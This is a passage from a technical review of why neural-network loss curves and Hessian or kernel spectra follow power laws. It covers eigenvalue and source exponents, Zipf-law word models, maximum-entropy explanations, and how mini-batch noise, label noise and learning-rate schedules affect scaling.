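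Images are also far from uniform. Chen and colleagues estimated the smoothness of the labels in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, relative to the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, and found it was far above 3/(d+1), which is about 0.004 for the first two and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. With these values of d, the theory predicts that the random initial output would badly damage the networks' performance. Chen and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that a fixed kernel can't fully explain how real networks perform. But the mismatch could come from these values of d alone, because the theorems assume inputs that fill all d dimensions, and Velikanov and Yarotsky point out that real images occupy a tiny, effectively low-dimensional part of pixel space.

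Their 2021 fits to MNIST, α ≈ 1.35 and β ≈ 1.33, would suit a much smaller d. Solving α = 1 + 1/d gives d ≈ 2.9, and the sharp-boundary formula β = 1 + 1/d gives d ≈ 3.0. So for this kernel, MNIST behaves roughly like three-dimensional data with sharp boundaries between classes. This only describes the fit, since the theory did not predict d in advance and the agreement between the two values could be a coincidence.

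How fast the error falls with more examples also depends on the architecture. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) considers targets that depend on only a small patch of the input. With a fully connected kernel, the error falls as n^(−2m/(2m + p)), where n is the number of examples, p is the input dimension and m is the number of derivatives the target has. For m = 2 and p = 784, the exponent is only −0.005. With the kernel of a hierarchical convolutional network, which combines small patches into larger ones, the exponent depends on the dimension of the patch instead of the whole input.

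### Exponents measured on images

For image data, then, researchers have to measure the exponents. The obvious method is to compute the kernel matrix on a dataset, find its eigenvalues and fit a line on log-log axes. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, show that this can go wrong even when the power law is exact. They drew 2,000 examples from an artificial problem with known exponents and compared the direct fit with an indirect method:

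| | α | β | Implied ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| Direct fit | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| Indirect method | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.27 |

The direct fit fails because a finite sample gives accurate estimates of only the first few eigenvalues, and on real data those few often depart from the power law. The errors in α and β also compound. With the true exponents, training must run about 4,600 times as long to reduce the loss tenfold, but the direct fit implies only about 270 times. Velikanov and Yarotsky fitted their MNIST eigenvalues directly, so their exponents may contain a similar error.

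The indirect method measures how two quantities change with the number of examples n. The first is 1/Tr(K_n^(−1)), where K_n is the kernel matrix on n examples and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Under the capacity condition, this quantity falls as n^(−α). The second is the error on new data after kernel regression fits the n examples exactly. The regression captures roughly the first n modes, so without label noise the error falls as n^(−(β−1)).

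Simon and colleagues applied this method to the kernel of a convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They fitted lines only to the tails of the plots, where n is large, and found clear power laws on all four datasets. The two exponents were similar, so ξ = (β − 1)/α is roughly 1 − 1/α, as it is for a target with a sharp boundary. The error curves did not visibly level off at a noise floor.

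They then used the exponents to predict how the error on new data changes with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that stops the model from fitting the training examples exactly. They set one constant per curve so that theory and experiment agreed for an exact fit. The predictions closely matched the measured errors over the rest of the range, including when the researchers added noise to the labels. As predicted, a nearly exact fit gave the lowest error with the original labels, but not when enough noise was added.

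This is good evidence that two exponents capture much of what matters about these datasets for a fixed convolutional kernel. It is only indirect evidence about loss curves, because the experiment varied regularisation rather than training time. Simon and colleagues see no clear reason why natural data should produce power laws in both the eigenvalues and the target, and call this a major open question.

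## Why would the eigenvalues follow a power law?

Kernel smoothness may explain the power law. Researchers have also proposed that the data already contain a power law that carries over to the network's Hessian, or that training tends to lead to parameters at which the spectrum has this form.

### Inputs with a power-law covariance

In linear regression, the Hessian is a property of the inputs alone. For the model f(x) = w·x with loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient on one example is (w·x − y)x. Differentiating again gives the matrix xxᵀ, and averaging over the data gives

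H = E[xxᵀ]

If the inputs have mean zero, this is their covariance matrix. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the inputs along eigenvector i, so any power law in the variances is also a power law in the curvatures. The targets y don't appear in this matrix, so they affect the starting error in each mode, and hence β, but not α.

Natural images have such a covariance. As Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, explain, images are approximately translation-invariant, meaning that the correlation between two pixels depends only on their displacement. Take a row of N pixels joined into a ring, with covariance c(m − n) between pixels m and n. Multiplying this matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

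Σ c(m − n) e^(2πikn/N) (over n) = e^(2πikm/N) · Σ c(r) e^(−2πikr/N) (over r)

The result is the same wave times a constant, so every wave is an eigenvector. The eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is the power spectrum at k, which measures how strongly that frequency is present in the data. Real images do not wrap around at the edges, but *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* cites a theorem of Szegő to show that the eigenvalues of a large covariance matrix of this type still follow the power spectrum.

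In two dimensions, a wave of frequency k has a rank i proportional to k², as in the kernel calculation. If the power spectrum of an image falls as k^(−κ), then

λ_i ∝ i^(−κ/2), so α = κ/2

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu measured the covariance of CIFAR-10 directly in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026). The fitted α was 1.29 over the first 100 ranks and 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200, which would correspond to κ of about 2.6 to 2.7. Power-law covariances are also common outside image data, and *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) mentions examples ranging from neural populations to proteins.

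The covariance leaves out much of what distinguishes one image from another. Each wave in an image has an amplitude and a phase, and for translation-invariant data the covariance depends only on the amplitudes. The phases encode edges and other higher-order structure. Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches with the phases swapped between the classes. The swap made little difference early in training but hurt performance later, so the network had begun to use the phases. A linear model's Hessian doesn't capture this information, so the input covariance can't by itself determine the later part of such a network's loss curve.

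### From the inputs to the hidden layers

A neural network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function, and it repeats this in every layer. Paquette and colleagues ask whether a power law survives one such step. They assume Gaussian inputs with α > 1, random Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation of degree p, and prove that for nearly all ranks j the eigenvalues of the output covariance are of order

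(ln^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

The exponent is unchanged, but the power law gains a logarithmic factor when p is 2 or more. Squaring a weighted sum of inputs produces products of pairs of inputs, and the logarithm comes from the number of these products. The product of the inputs ranked a and b has variance proportional to (ab)^(−α), and about X ln X pairs have ab ≤ X. For X = 100 there are 482 such pairs, compared with 100 single inputs. A variance proportional to X^(−α) therefore appears at rank j ≈ X ln X instead of rank X, and solving for X gives the formula for p = 2.

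This factor affects the exponents researchers fit. For Gaussian inputs with α = 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted slopes between 1.06 and 1.17 after one quadratic or cubic layer, although the theorem gives 1.31 in the limit. ReLU layers and real CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly in their simulations, but the theorem covers neither.

They also fitted the spectrum of CIFAR-10 at each layer of three complete networks, using ranks 11 to 200. The inputs had an exponent of 1.35. With random weights, the exponent fell from layer to layer in a fully connected network but stayed between 1.13 and 1.34 in a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. After training, the last layer had an exponent of 1.40 in the ResNet, 1.46 in another convolutional network and 1.53 in the fully connected one. A straight line explained at least 97% of the variance in every layer, but the fitted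 ranks span less than a factor of 20, so other shapes could also fit.

Training can also impose its own exponent. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) found power laws in the intermediate layers of several types of image network, and networks with α close to 1 tended to perform better on new tasks. Their work followed a finding that in the visual cortex of mice, the variance of the n-th component falls as 1/n (α = 1). One of the training methods they studied, Barlow Twins, penalises correlations between features. They note that a strong enough penalty would force α to 0, whatever the exponent of the images.

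These exponents describe the covariance of a layer's activations, not the curvature of the loss. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, partly connect the two by treating each layer as a linear regression on its input vector h. If the layer computes y = Wh, the gradient for one example is the gradient with respect to y multiplied by h. They argue that in wide layers these two factors behave almost as if they were independent, so the average squared gradient along eigenvector i of E[hhᵀ] is proportional to the eigenvalue λ_i. In a transformer language model, the predicted total squared gradient for a layer was mostly within 5% of the measured one, even though the totals varied by orders of magnitude between layers and over training.

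If the same independence holds for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a layer, its eigenvalues are products λ_i μ_j, where the μ_j describe the curvature with respect to the layer's output. Suppose that λ_i ∝ i^(−α) and μ_j ∝ j^(−γ). The number of products above a threshold x is then roughly

Σ (x j^γ)^(−1/α) = x^(−1/α) Σ j^(−γ/α) (over j)

If γ > α, the sum converges and the products follow a power law with exponent α. If γ < α, the same argument with the two factors swapped gives exponent γ. The flatter spectrum therefore determines the exponent, so a layer's inputs set its curvature exponent only if the spectrum on the output side falls off faster.

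Linear networks provide an exact example of curvature that doesn't come from the input covariance. Singh and colleagues consider inputs that have been whitened, meaning rescaled to have equal variance in all directions. In a linear network with two layers, the nonzero Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are then proportional to

σ_i²(W_1) + σ_j²(W_2)

where σ_i(W) is the i-th singular value of a weight matrix, the factor by which it stretches vectors along its i-th principal direction. When the two layers are balanced and the network fits every label, these values depend on the proportion of examples in each class. Unequal classes therefore produce unequal curvatures even though the input covariance is flat. With unwhitened images, the predicted relation between class proportions and the largest eigenvalue broke down, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the geometry of the inputs.

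### Zipf's law as a spectrum

Word frequencies link data to curvature more directly. The linear word model of Kunstner and Bach represents the current word by a vector x with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere. A d × d matrix W, where d is the vocabulary size, turns x into a score for every possible next word.

For an example whose current word is word i, the matrix xxᵀ has a single 1 in the i-th place on its diagonal. Averaging over the text gives

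E[xxᵀ] = diag(π_1, π_2, …, π_d)

where π_i is the frequency of word i. The full Hessian contains d copies of this matrix, one for each possible next word. If a text has three words with frequencies 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, these are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, three times each. A rare word has low curvature because its row of W affects the loss only when the word occurs.

The repetition stretches all the ranks by a factor of d without changing the exponent, which is α = 1 under Zipf's law.

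The model also determines the source exponent. The best value for the entry of W that links current word i to next word j is π_(j|i), the probability that j follows i. If W starts at zero, the excess loss in the row for word i is

½ π_i Σ π_(j|i)² (over j)

Kunstner and Bach assume that, for every current word, the sorted next-word probabilities follow the same power law. They don't require the most likely next word to be the same in each case. The sum is then equal for all i, so the excess loss is proportional to π_i and β = α. With step size 1/π_1, the fraction of the excess loss that remains after t steps is

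r(t) = Σ k^(−α)(1 − k^(−α))^(2t) / Σ k^(−α) (over k = 1, …, d)

For α > 1 and a large vocabulary, this approaches the power law

r(t) ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) / (α Σ k^(−α)) · (2t)^(−(1−1/α))

For α = 1 it does not, and the proof shows why. Write each rank as k = d^z, so that z runs from 0 for the commonest word to 1 for the rarest. Equal intervals of z hold equal shares of the excess loss. After t = ½d^τ steps, the loss from the word at z has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−d^(τ−z)). When d is large, this factor is almost 0 for z < τ and almost 1 for z > τ. Gradient descent has learned the words below τ and hardly touched the others, so the remaining fraction is

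r = 1 − τ = 1 − ln(2t)/ln d

The boundary between learned and unlearned words is sharp only for enormous vocabularies. With d = 32,000 and exact Zipf frequencies, evaluating the full sum gives noticeably lower losses:

| Steps | Excess loss remaining, limiting formula | Full sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 62% |
| 100 | 49% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 4% |

The full sum reaches one half after about 38 steps, while the limiting formula gives 90. But until t approaches the vocabulary size, the full sum is close to (ln(d/2t) − 0.58)/(ln d + 0.58), which is a straight line against ln t, like the limiting formula.

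### Why is an exponent of 1 the hardest case?

Kunstner and Bach call α = 1 the worst case for gradient descent. Applying their formulas to 32,000 words shows how both larger and smaller exponents make the problem easier:

| α | Frequency of rarest word relative to commonest | Share of excess loss in the 100 commonest words | Steps to reduce the excess loss to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/179 | 5% | about 110 |
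| 1 | 1/32,000 | 47% | about 3,750 |
| 2 | about 1/10⁹ | 99% | about 15 |

With α = 2, the rarest words have almost no curvature, but they account for so little of the loss that gradient descent doesn't need to fit them. With α = 1/2, most of the loss is in the rarer words, but their curvature is not much lower than that of the common ones. With α = 1, a large share of the loss is in words whose curvature is thousands of times smaller than the largest curvature.

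Experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, agree with the predicted dependence on vocabulary size. Kunstner and Bach built vocabularies of d tokens (words or pieces of words), with d between 1,000 and 31,622, and counted the steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε. The number of steps grew approximately as d^(1−ε), with a constant fitted to the data. For small ε, this is nearly proportional to d.

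Their analysis covers squared loss, but part of the result carries over to cross-entropy. If the model currently gives the next words probabilities q_j after word i, the curvature matrix for row i is

π_i (diag(q) − qqᵀ)

At the start of training, all d words are equally likely, and the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix all equal π_i/d, which still follows Zipf's law. After training, the q_j follow their own power law, and the eigenvalues lie between successive values of π_i q_j in sorted order. If both factors have exponent 1, the curvatures are roughly proportional to 1/(ij). This is again the problem of counting pairs of ranks, so the exponent stays at 1, with a logarithmic factor. But the curvatures have changed during training, so the formula for r(t) no longer applies.

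The input embeddings of a larger language model have a similar structure, because a word's vector affects the output only when the word appears in the text. The model's other layers combine information from many words, and their curvature does not follow directly from word frequencies.

### The maximum-entropy argument

Xie and colleagues instead look for the origin of the power law in the trained network. They use a maximum-entropy argument inspired by statistical physics and the spectra of natural proteins, and Tang and colleagues keep this explanation for language models. The principle is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that satisfy certain conditions. For a density of eigenvalues p(λ), the entropy is −∫ p ln p dλ, which is large when the eigenvalues are widely spread.

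A power law follows if the average of ln λ is part of the problem. Suppose that we maximise

−∫ p ln p dλ − μ ∫ p ln λ dλ

over densities that integrate to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(λ) to zero gives

−ln p − 1 − μ ln λ − ν = 0, so p(λ) ∝ λ^(−μ)

where ν is the multiplier that fixes the total at 1. The density exponent δ is simply μ. A different condition would have given a different distribution. Using the average of λ instead of ln λ gives an exponential, and using the averages of ln λ and (ln λ)² gives a lognormal. The explanation therefore rests on the reason for including ln λ and nothing else.

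Nor does the argument supply the exponent. If the eigenvalues lie above a cutoff λ_min and the average of ln(λ/λ_min) must equal m, the solution has δ = 1 + 1/m, so

α = 1/(δ − 1) = m

This average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of α, so setting the condition from a measured spectrum is the same calculation as fitting the exponent to that spectrum.

The volume around a minimum is a natural reason for ln λ to appear. The region where the excess loss is at most ε is an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/λ_i) along eigenvector i. Its volume is proportional to the product of all the λ_i^(−1/2), so

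ln(volume) = constant − ½ Σ ln λ_i

Training may favour minima with a large volume because random steps are more likely to find them and stay there. If so, the objective contains the term −½ ln λ with some positive weight c, which gives p(λ) ∝ λ^(−c/2). This density falls with λ, as observed.

The argument depends on the sign of the ln λ term. The determinant of the Hessian, which is the product of its eigenvalues, is the volume of the box that the Hessian makes out of a unit cube. Rewarding the logarithm of this volume would add +ln λ to the objective and give a density that rises with λ, with most eigenvalues near the upper limit. A maximum-entropy argument for the observed spectra must therefore use the volume of the low-loss region, which shrinks as the determinant grows. If the average of ln λ is a fixed condition instead of a reward, its value determines the sign, and appealing to volume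 adds nothing to the explanation.

Even with the correct sign, the weight is arbitrary. A weight of c = 1 gives δ = 1/2, whereas α = 1 requires δ = 2, and so c = 4. The exponent also depends on whether we maximise the entropy of the distribution of λ or of ln λ. With the same μ, using ln λ gives δ = μ + 1, which for μ = 2 changes α from 1 to 1/2.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, obtain a related logarithm from a model of training. They describe training as a compromise between low loss and staying close to the initial random distribution, with a "temperature" that sets the balance. Averaging over the weights of the last layer leaves a negative power of a determinant of the feature matrix. From this they propose a general form for the matrices of a trained network. If we ignore the initial distribution and the repulsion between eigenvalues,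 and treat all directions alike, it reduces to

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−a) e^(−b/λ)

For λ well above b this is a power law, and below b the density quickly vanishes. The exponential factor comes from how well the features can fit the labels, and it provides the lower cutoff that we have to assume in the plain maximum-entropy argument. In the full model, more structure in the eigenvectors weakens the repulsion, which makes the power-law tail heavier. The exponent still depends on parameters that the theory doesn't fix.

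Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted this form to the smallest NTK eigenvalues of three convolutional networks, computed on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images before and after training. The NTK matrix for a larger sample would include smaller eigenvalues, so the cutoff may depend on the number of images.

### Comparing the explanations with measurements

| Explanation | Exponent α | Dependence on the data | Power law in an untrained network? |
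|---|---|---|---|
| Input covariance | that of the inputs, about 1.3 for CIFAR-10 | direct | yes |
| Word frequencies | about 1 | through the frequencies | yes |
| Kernel smoothness | 1 + 1/d for ReLU networks | through the input dimension d | yes |
| Maximum entropy | not predicted | not specified | not expected |

LeNet's Hessian passed the power-law test only after training, which seems to favour maximum entropy. But the first three explanations in the table concern the Gauss-Newton matrix, and an untrained network's large errors can make the remainder R an important part of its Hessian. The covariance of the gradients contains no second derivatives of the network, and it followed a power law in LeNet both before training and after training on random labels. We would expect this if the power law came from the inputs or the architecture. Measuring the Gauss-Newton spectrum of the same network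 before and after training would be a clearer test.

The size of the exponent is harder to explain by the inputs alone. LeNet's Hessian exponents were between 1.01 and 1.10 on four image datasets, below the 1.3 of the CIFAR-10 covariance. They are close to the Zipf value, but LeNet was not trained on text. Hodgkinson and colleagues make a more general objection that if the data determined the exponent, different architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and they don't. Their evidence comes from weight matrices, but the gradient covariances on MNIST also support the objection, with an exponent of 1.30 for trained LeNet and 0.87 for a fully connected network.

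Hodgkinson and colleagues also reject two explanations that rely on heavy-tailed matrix entries, because the entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed even though the eigenvalues are. The first explanation is that random matrices with independent, heavy-tailed entries have heavy-tailed spectra. The second is that repeated multiplication by random factors during training can produce such entries.

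Whitening the training images would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. It flattens a linear model's spectrum, but a wide ReLU network would keep the power law that comes from the kink in its kernel. If a trained convolutional network had the same exponent with and without whitening, the covariance of its inputs could not be the source of the power law.

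## What does mini-batch noise do to the loss curve?

Random mini-batches add a noise term to the excess loss. If the model can fit every target exactly, this noise fades as the fit improves, and it leaves the loss exponent ξ unchanged unless β > 2α. If the targets contain random errors, part of the noise never fades, so at a constant step size the loss levels off above L*. Getting closer to L* requires smaller steps or averaging the parameters over many steps.

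### The error in each mode

Suppose a model is linear in its parameters and is trained with squared loss on targets y = w*·x + ε, where ε is a random error, called label noise, with variance σ². Even the best parameters then have a loss of L* = σ²/2.

Let v_i be the average squared distance from the minimum along eigenvector i, where the average is over the random choice of batches. For Gaussian inputs and batches of b new examples, one step gives

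v_i(t+1) = (1 − ηλ_i)² v_i(t) + (η²/b)·[2λ_i L(t) + λ_i² v_i(t)]

The first term is the full-batch result, and the rest comes from differences between examples. The gradient on one example is the prediction error times the input x. The average squared prediction error is 2L(t) and the average squared input along eigenvector i is λ_i, which gives the product 2λ_i L(t). The last term corrects for the dependence between the error and the input, and matters only in the steepest modes.

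Multiplying by λ_i/2 turns squared distances into excess losses. Without the small correction, the sum over all modes is

L(t) − L* = Σ E_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) + Σ K(t−1−s) L(s) (over s < t)

K(r) = (η²/b) Σ λ_i² (1 − ηλ_i)^(2r)

The first sum is the bias term and the second is the noise term. K describes how the noise from a single step decays over later steps. The noise at step s is proportional to L(s), the excess loss at that step plus σ²/2, so only the noise due to σ²/2 remains as the fit improves and the excess loss vanishes.

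K has the form of a full-batch loss curve for a problem whose modes start with excess losses proportional to λ_i², or i^(−2α). Putting 2α in place of β in ξ = (β − 1)/α gives

K(r) ∝ r^(−(2−1/α))

*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) and *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both start from an equation of this kind, called a Volterra equation.

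### A stricter limit on the step size

With mini-batches, the full-batch condition η < 2/λ_1 is no longer enough, because noise raises the loss and a higher loss produces more noise. Adding up K over all later steps gives the total excess loss that one unit of loss creates:

u ≈ (η/2b) Σ λ_i

Training is stable only if u < 1, so the limit on the learning rate η depends on the sum of the eigenvalues as well as on the largest one. For λ_i = 1/i and 150 million modes, the sum is about 19.4. With one example per batch, η must stay below about 0.1, compared with 2 for full-batch training. The limits from the sum and from the largest eigenvalue are similar at a batch size of about 20, and for much larger batches the largest eigenvalue sets the limit.

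In *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions*, Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022) analyze the case of infinitely many modes. For α > 1, the sum of the eigenvalues is finite, and SGD is stable if the step size is small enough. For α between ½ and 1, the sum is infinite. The loss then falls at first, almost as it would without noise, but eventually diverges at any step size. A smaller step size only delays the divergence. For α = ¾, halving a small step size makes the loss diverge about 16 times later. For α ≤ ½, the expected loss is infinite after a single step.

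### When does noise slow the power law?

Suppose that there is no label noise, so L* = 0 and all the noise fades. For α > 1 and a stable step size, Velikanov and colleagues find that the late loss is approximately

L(t) ≈ C_bias·t^(−(β−1)/α) + C_noise·t^(−(2−1/α))

The term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. If β < 2α, the problem is signal-dominated and ξ = (β − 1)/α, as in full-batch training. If β > 2α, it is noise-dominated and ξ = 2 − 1/α.

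The noise exponent is the exponent of K. Most of the noise enters early, when the loss is high, and it gives each tail mode i an excess loss proportional to i^(−2α). When β > 2α, the initial error contributes less than this to the tail modes, so most of the error that remains late in training comes from this early noise.

| Problem | α | β | ξ, full batch | ξ, mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
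| MNIST, kernel of a wide network | 1.37 | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sharp boundary, two input dimensions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random-network target, two input dimensions | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic problem of Velikanov and colleagues | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 4/3 |

For α > 1, the noise exponent 2 − 1/α lies between 1 and 2. Fading noise can therefore slow only loss curves that would otherwise fall faster than 1/t, so it can't cause a loss exponent as low as 0.25.

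Noise still raises a signal-dominated curve by a factor of 1/(1 − u). On log-log axes this shifts the curve upward without changing its slope, but when the slope is shallow, making up the difference takes much more training. With ξ = 0.25 and u = ½, the loss doubles, and training must run 16 times as long to bring it back down. A smaller step size reduces u but also slows the decay of the bias. The best compromise minimises η^(−ξ)/(1 − u), which gives u = ξ/(1 + ξ). For ξ = 0.25, the step size is then a fifth of the largest stable one, and noise raises the loss by a quarter.

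A noise-dominated curve can start with the full-batch slope and bend later. C_noise is roughly proportional to 1/b, and the two exponents differ by 2/3 in the synthetic problem from the table, so a batch ten times larger delays the bend there by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. With large batches and small steps, a realistic training run may end before the bend.

Earlier work covered parts of this. In *Tight nonparametric convergence rates for stochastic gradient descent under the noiseless linear model*, Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020) proved power-law rates for one-pass training with a constant step size and no label noise. Their exponents depend on the regularity of the solution and of the input features, which correspond here to (β − 1)/α and 2 − 1/α. In *Learning curves for SGD on structured features*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) showed that for Gaussian features, the eigenvalues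 and starting errors are enough to determine the expected loss.

For other features, Velikanov and colleagues show that two problems with identical eigenvalues and errors can have very different amounts of noise in the same mode. The linear word model of Kunstner and Bach is an extreme case. With one example per batch, a step changes only the current word's row of parameters. Without label noise, the average squared error for word i would shrink by the factor 1 − η(2 − η)π_i at every step, where π_i is the word's frequency. No noise would pass between words, and there would be no noise-dominated regime.

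Velikanov and colleagues therefore replace the exact noise with an approximation that depends only on the spectrum and the current errors. The approximation is exact for Gaussian features and for a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs on a regular grid. It also closely predicted the loss of a neural network on MNIST with batches of 10 and 100, and did similarly well for two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. All these image problems were signal-dominated. The proof covers a running total of t·L(t), and the formula for the loss at a single time assumes that the loss does not fluctuate around its trend.

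### A finite number of parameters

Paquette and colleagues study a model with p parameters that sees only p random combinations of the inputs. The targets have no label noise, and training makes one pass at a constant step size. Apart from constant factors, the loss is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Size |
|---|---|
| Bias | t^(−(β−1)/α) |
| Noise | t^(−(2−1/α)) |
| Distortion | (1/p)·t^(−(1−1/α)) |
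| Floor | p^(−(β−1)) if β < α + 1, otherwise p^(−α) |

The distortion term arises because each random combination mixes all the inputs, which spreads a small part of the error in the leading modes over many shallow ones. The effect is the same as if about 1/p of the squared starting distance were spread evenly across all directions. Equal distances correspond to β = α, so the exponent is 1 − 1/α.

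Different terms dominate in different phases:

| Phase | Condition | Terms that shape the loss curve, from early to late |
|---|---|---|
| I | β < α + 1, or α < ½ | bias, floor |
| II | α > 1 and α + 1 < β < 2α | bias, distortion, floor |
| III | α > 1 and β > 2α | noise, distortion, floor |
| IV | ½ < α < 1 and β > α + 1 | bias, noise, floor |

The "+3" in the paper's title refers to subdivisions of phases I and IV. Within each phase, the subdivisions have the same terms in the loss curve but differ in the best model size for a given amount of computation. For α < 1, the sum of the eigenvalues grows with the problem size, so Paquette and colleagues shrink the step size accordingly.

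The boundary between phases II and III is again β = 2α. For example, α = 1.4 and β = 3.8 fall in phase III. With these values, p = 10,000 and η = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the loss falls with exponent 1.29 for the first 10,000 steps. Distortion then reduces the exponent to 0.29 until the loss reaches its floor at about 400,000 steps. Over this second part, the number of steps grows 40-fold but the loss falls only by a factor of about three. Full-batch training would start with an exponent of 2 and reach the distorted part after about 200 steps. Noise therefore makes the first part of the curve much longer but does not change the second part.

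The measured slope of a loss curve can depend on the size of the simulation and on when in training the slope is measured. In phase III, the noise term dominates only after an initial period, so a small simulation may show the bias exponent instead of the noise exponent. MNIST has β well below α + 1, which puts it in phase I, where the loss follows the bias term until it reaches its floor.

### Label noise and the plateau

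Label noise changes this picture because the noise term no longer fades. At a constant step size, every mode eventually loses as much excess loss per step as it gains from new noise. The balance is at

E_i ≈ (ηλ_i/2b)·L

Adding up the modes gives L − L* = uL, so the loss levels off at

L = L*/(1 − u)

With u = 0.1, the plateau is 11% above L*. If someone fits a power law plus a constant to such a curve, the constant will estimate the plateau instead of L*. The model's finite size adds a further constant to the loss.

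Li and colleagues obtain the same behaviour for a model with p parameters. They require α > 1, a sufficiently small step size and inputs without extreme outliers. Up to constant factors, the excess loss after t steps of constant size is

p^(−(β−1)) + (ηt)^(−ξ) + ησ²/b

where ξ is the full-batch exponent (β − 1)/α. A larger step reduces the bias faster but raises the plateau. If the step size is tuned to the length of the run, the best final loss falls only as t^(−ξ/(1+ξ)). This describes a comparison between runs of different lengths. Within each run, the loss still falls with exponent ξ before it reaches the plateau.

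### Smaller steps and averaging

If the step size shrinks, the plateau disappears gradually. At the plateau, the noise in mode i is proportional to λ_i, so the accumulated noise decays like a starting error with β = α, with exponent 1 − 1/α. The noise therefore lasts much longer when the spectrum falls slowly. Li and colleagues call the sum of the step sizes intrinsic time, measured here in units where λ_1 = 1. If new noise stopped while gradient descent continued, about 5% of the accumulated noise would remain after an intrinsic time of 1,000 for α = 1.5, but about 45% would remain for α = 1.1.

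Averaging the parameters over the last N steps has a similar effect at a constant step size. In mode i, the noise at one step is nearly independent of the noise a few multiples of 1/(ηλ_i) steps later, so N steps contain roughly ηλ_iN independent values. The average removes most of the noise in modes with eigenvalues above 1/(ηN) and hardly any in the others. There are about k = (ηN)^(1/α) modes above this boundary, and each keeps an excess loss of about σ²/(2bN). The modes below it contribute a similar total, so the remaining noise is of order

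σ²k/(bN) ∝ N^(−(1−1/α))

Averaging the iterates gives the same exponent as shrinking the step size. The average should leave out the start of training, when the bias is large. If it includes every step, the leftover error in the steep modes shrinks only as 1/t, so the excess loss can't fall faster than 1/t².

### Why the loss drops late in training

Many language-model developers keep the step size constant for most of the run and reduce it near the end, after a brief warm-up at the start. During this warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss typically falls slowly and then drops sharply once the decay begins. The functional scaling law of Li and colleagues explains the drop. In intrinsic time T, the excess loss is, up to constant factors,

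p^(−(β−1)) + (1+T)^(−ξ) + ∫ (1+T−z)^(−(2−1/α))·[(1+z)^(−ξ) + σ²]·(η(z)/b) dz (from 0 to T)

The bias depends on the schedule only through the total T, while the noise depends on when the large steps occurred, and recent ones affect it most. Large steps in the stable phase reduce the bias quickly, but the noise offsets part of the resulting drop in the loss. When the steps shrink, the noise in the steep modes soon disappears and the loss falls towards the bias curve.

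Suppose two runs of 100,000 steps start with the same step size and end at a hundred-thousandth of it. In the first, the step size decays exponentially throughout, and the intrinsic time is only 8.7% of what a constant step size would give. In the second, the decay occupies only the last 20% of the run, and the figure is 82%. The second run therefore ends with a bias about 1.75 times smaller for ξ = 0.25. Its shorter decay also leaves about 1.5 times as much noise for α = 1.35. Which effect matters more depends on how large the bias and the noise are.

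Li and colleagues also derive how the final excess loss falls with the total number of examples D when the step size and schedule are tuned for each D and the model is large enough not to limit the result:

| Schedule | Exponent of D, β < α | Exponent of D, β ≥ α |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ξ/(1+ξ) | ξ/(1+ξ) |
| Exponential decay | ξ, with a logarithmic penalty | 1 − 1/β, with a logarithmic penalty |
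| Warmup-stable-decay | ξ | 1 − 1/β, with a smaller logarithmic penalty |

The exponent 1 − 1/β follows from a trade-off in the number of modes learned, k. Learning k modes from D examples leaves noise of order k/D, while the unlearned modes contribute a bias of order k^(−(β−1)) to the excess loss. The best k balances the two, at about D^(1/β). But with the largest stable step size, gradient descent learns only about D^(1/α) modes from D examples. If β < α, this is fewer than the best k, so the bias limits the final loss and the exponent is ξ.

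For ξ = 0.25 and β < α, reducing the final excess loss tenfold takes 100,000 times as many examples with a constant step size, but only 10,000 times as many with warmup-stable-decay. In this case, label noise therefore lowers the exponent only if the step size stays constant.

In simulations with α = 4 and β = 3, the formula closely followed the average of 1,000 runs for several schedules, including one in which the step size repeatedly rose and fell. Li and colleagues then applied it to language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters. They fitted its constants to a run whose step size dropped abruptly 80% and 90% of the way through, and for both model sizes they used the fit to predict the loss accurately under two other schedules. For another model with 1 billion parameters, they searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This schedule resembled warmup-stable-decay,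 with a final step size far below the usual tenth of the peak, and it gave a lower loss than the three standard schedules they tested.

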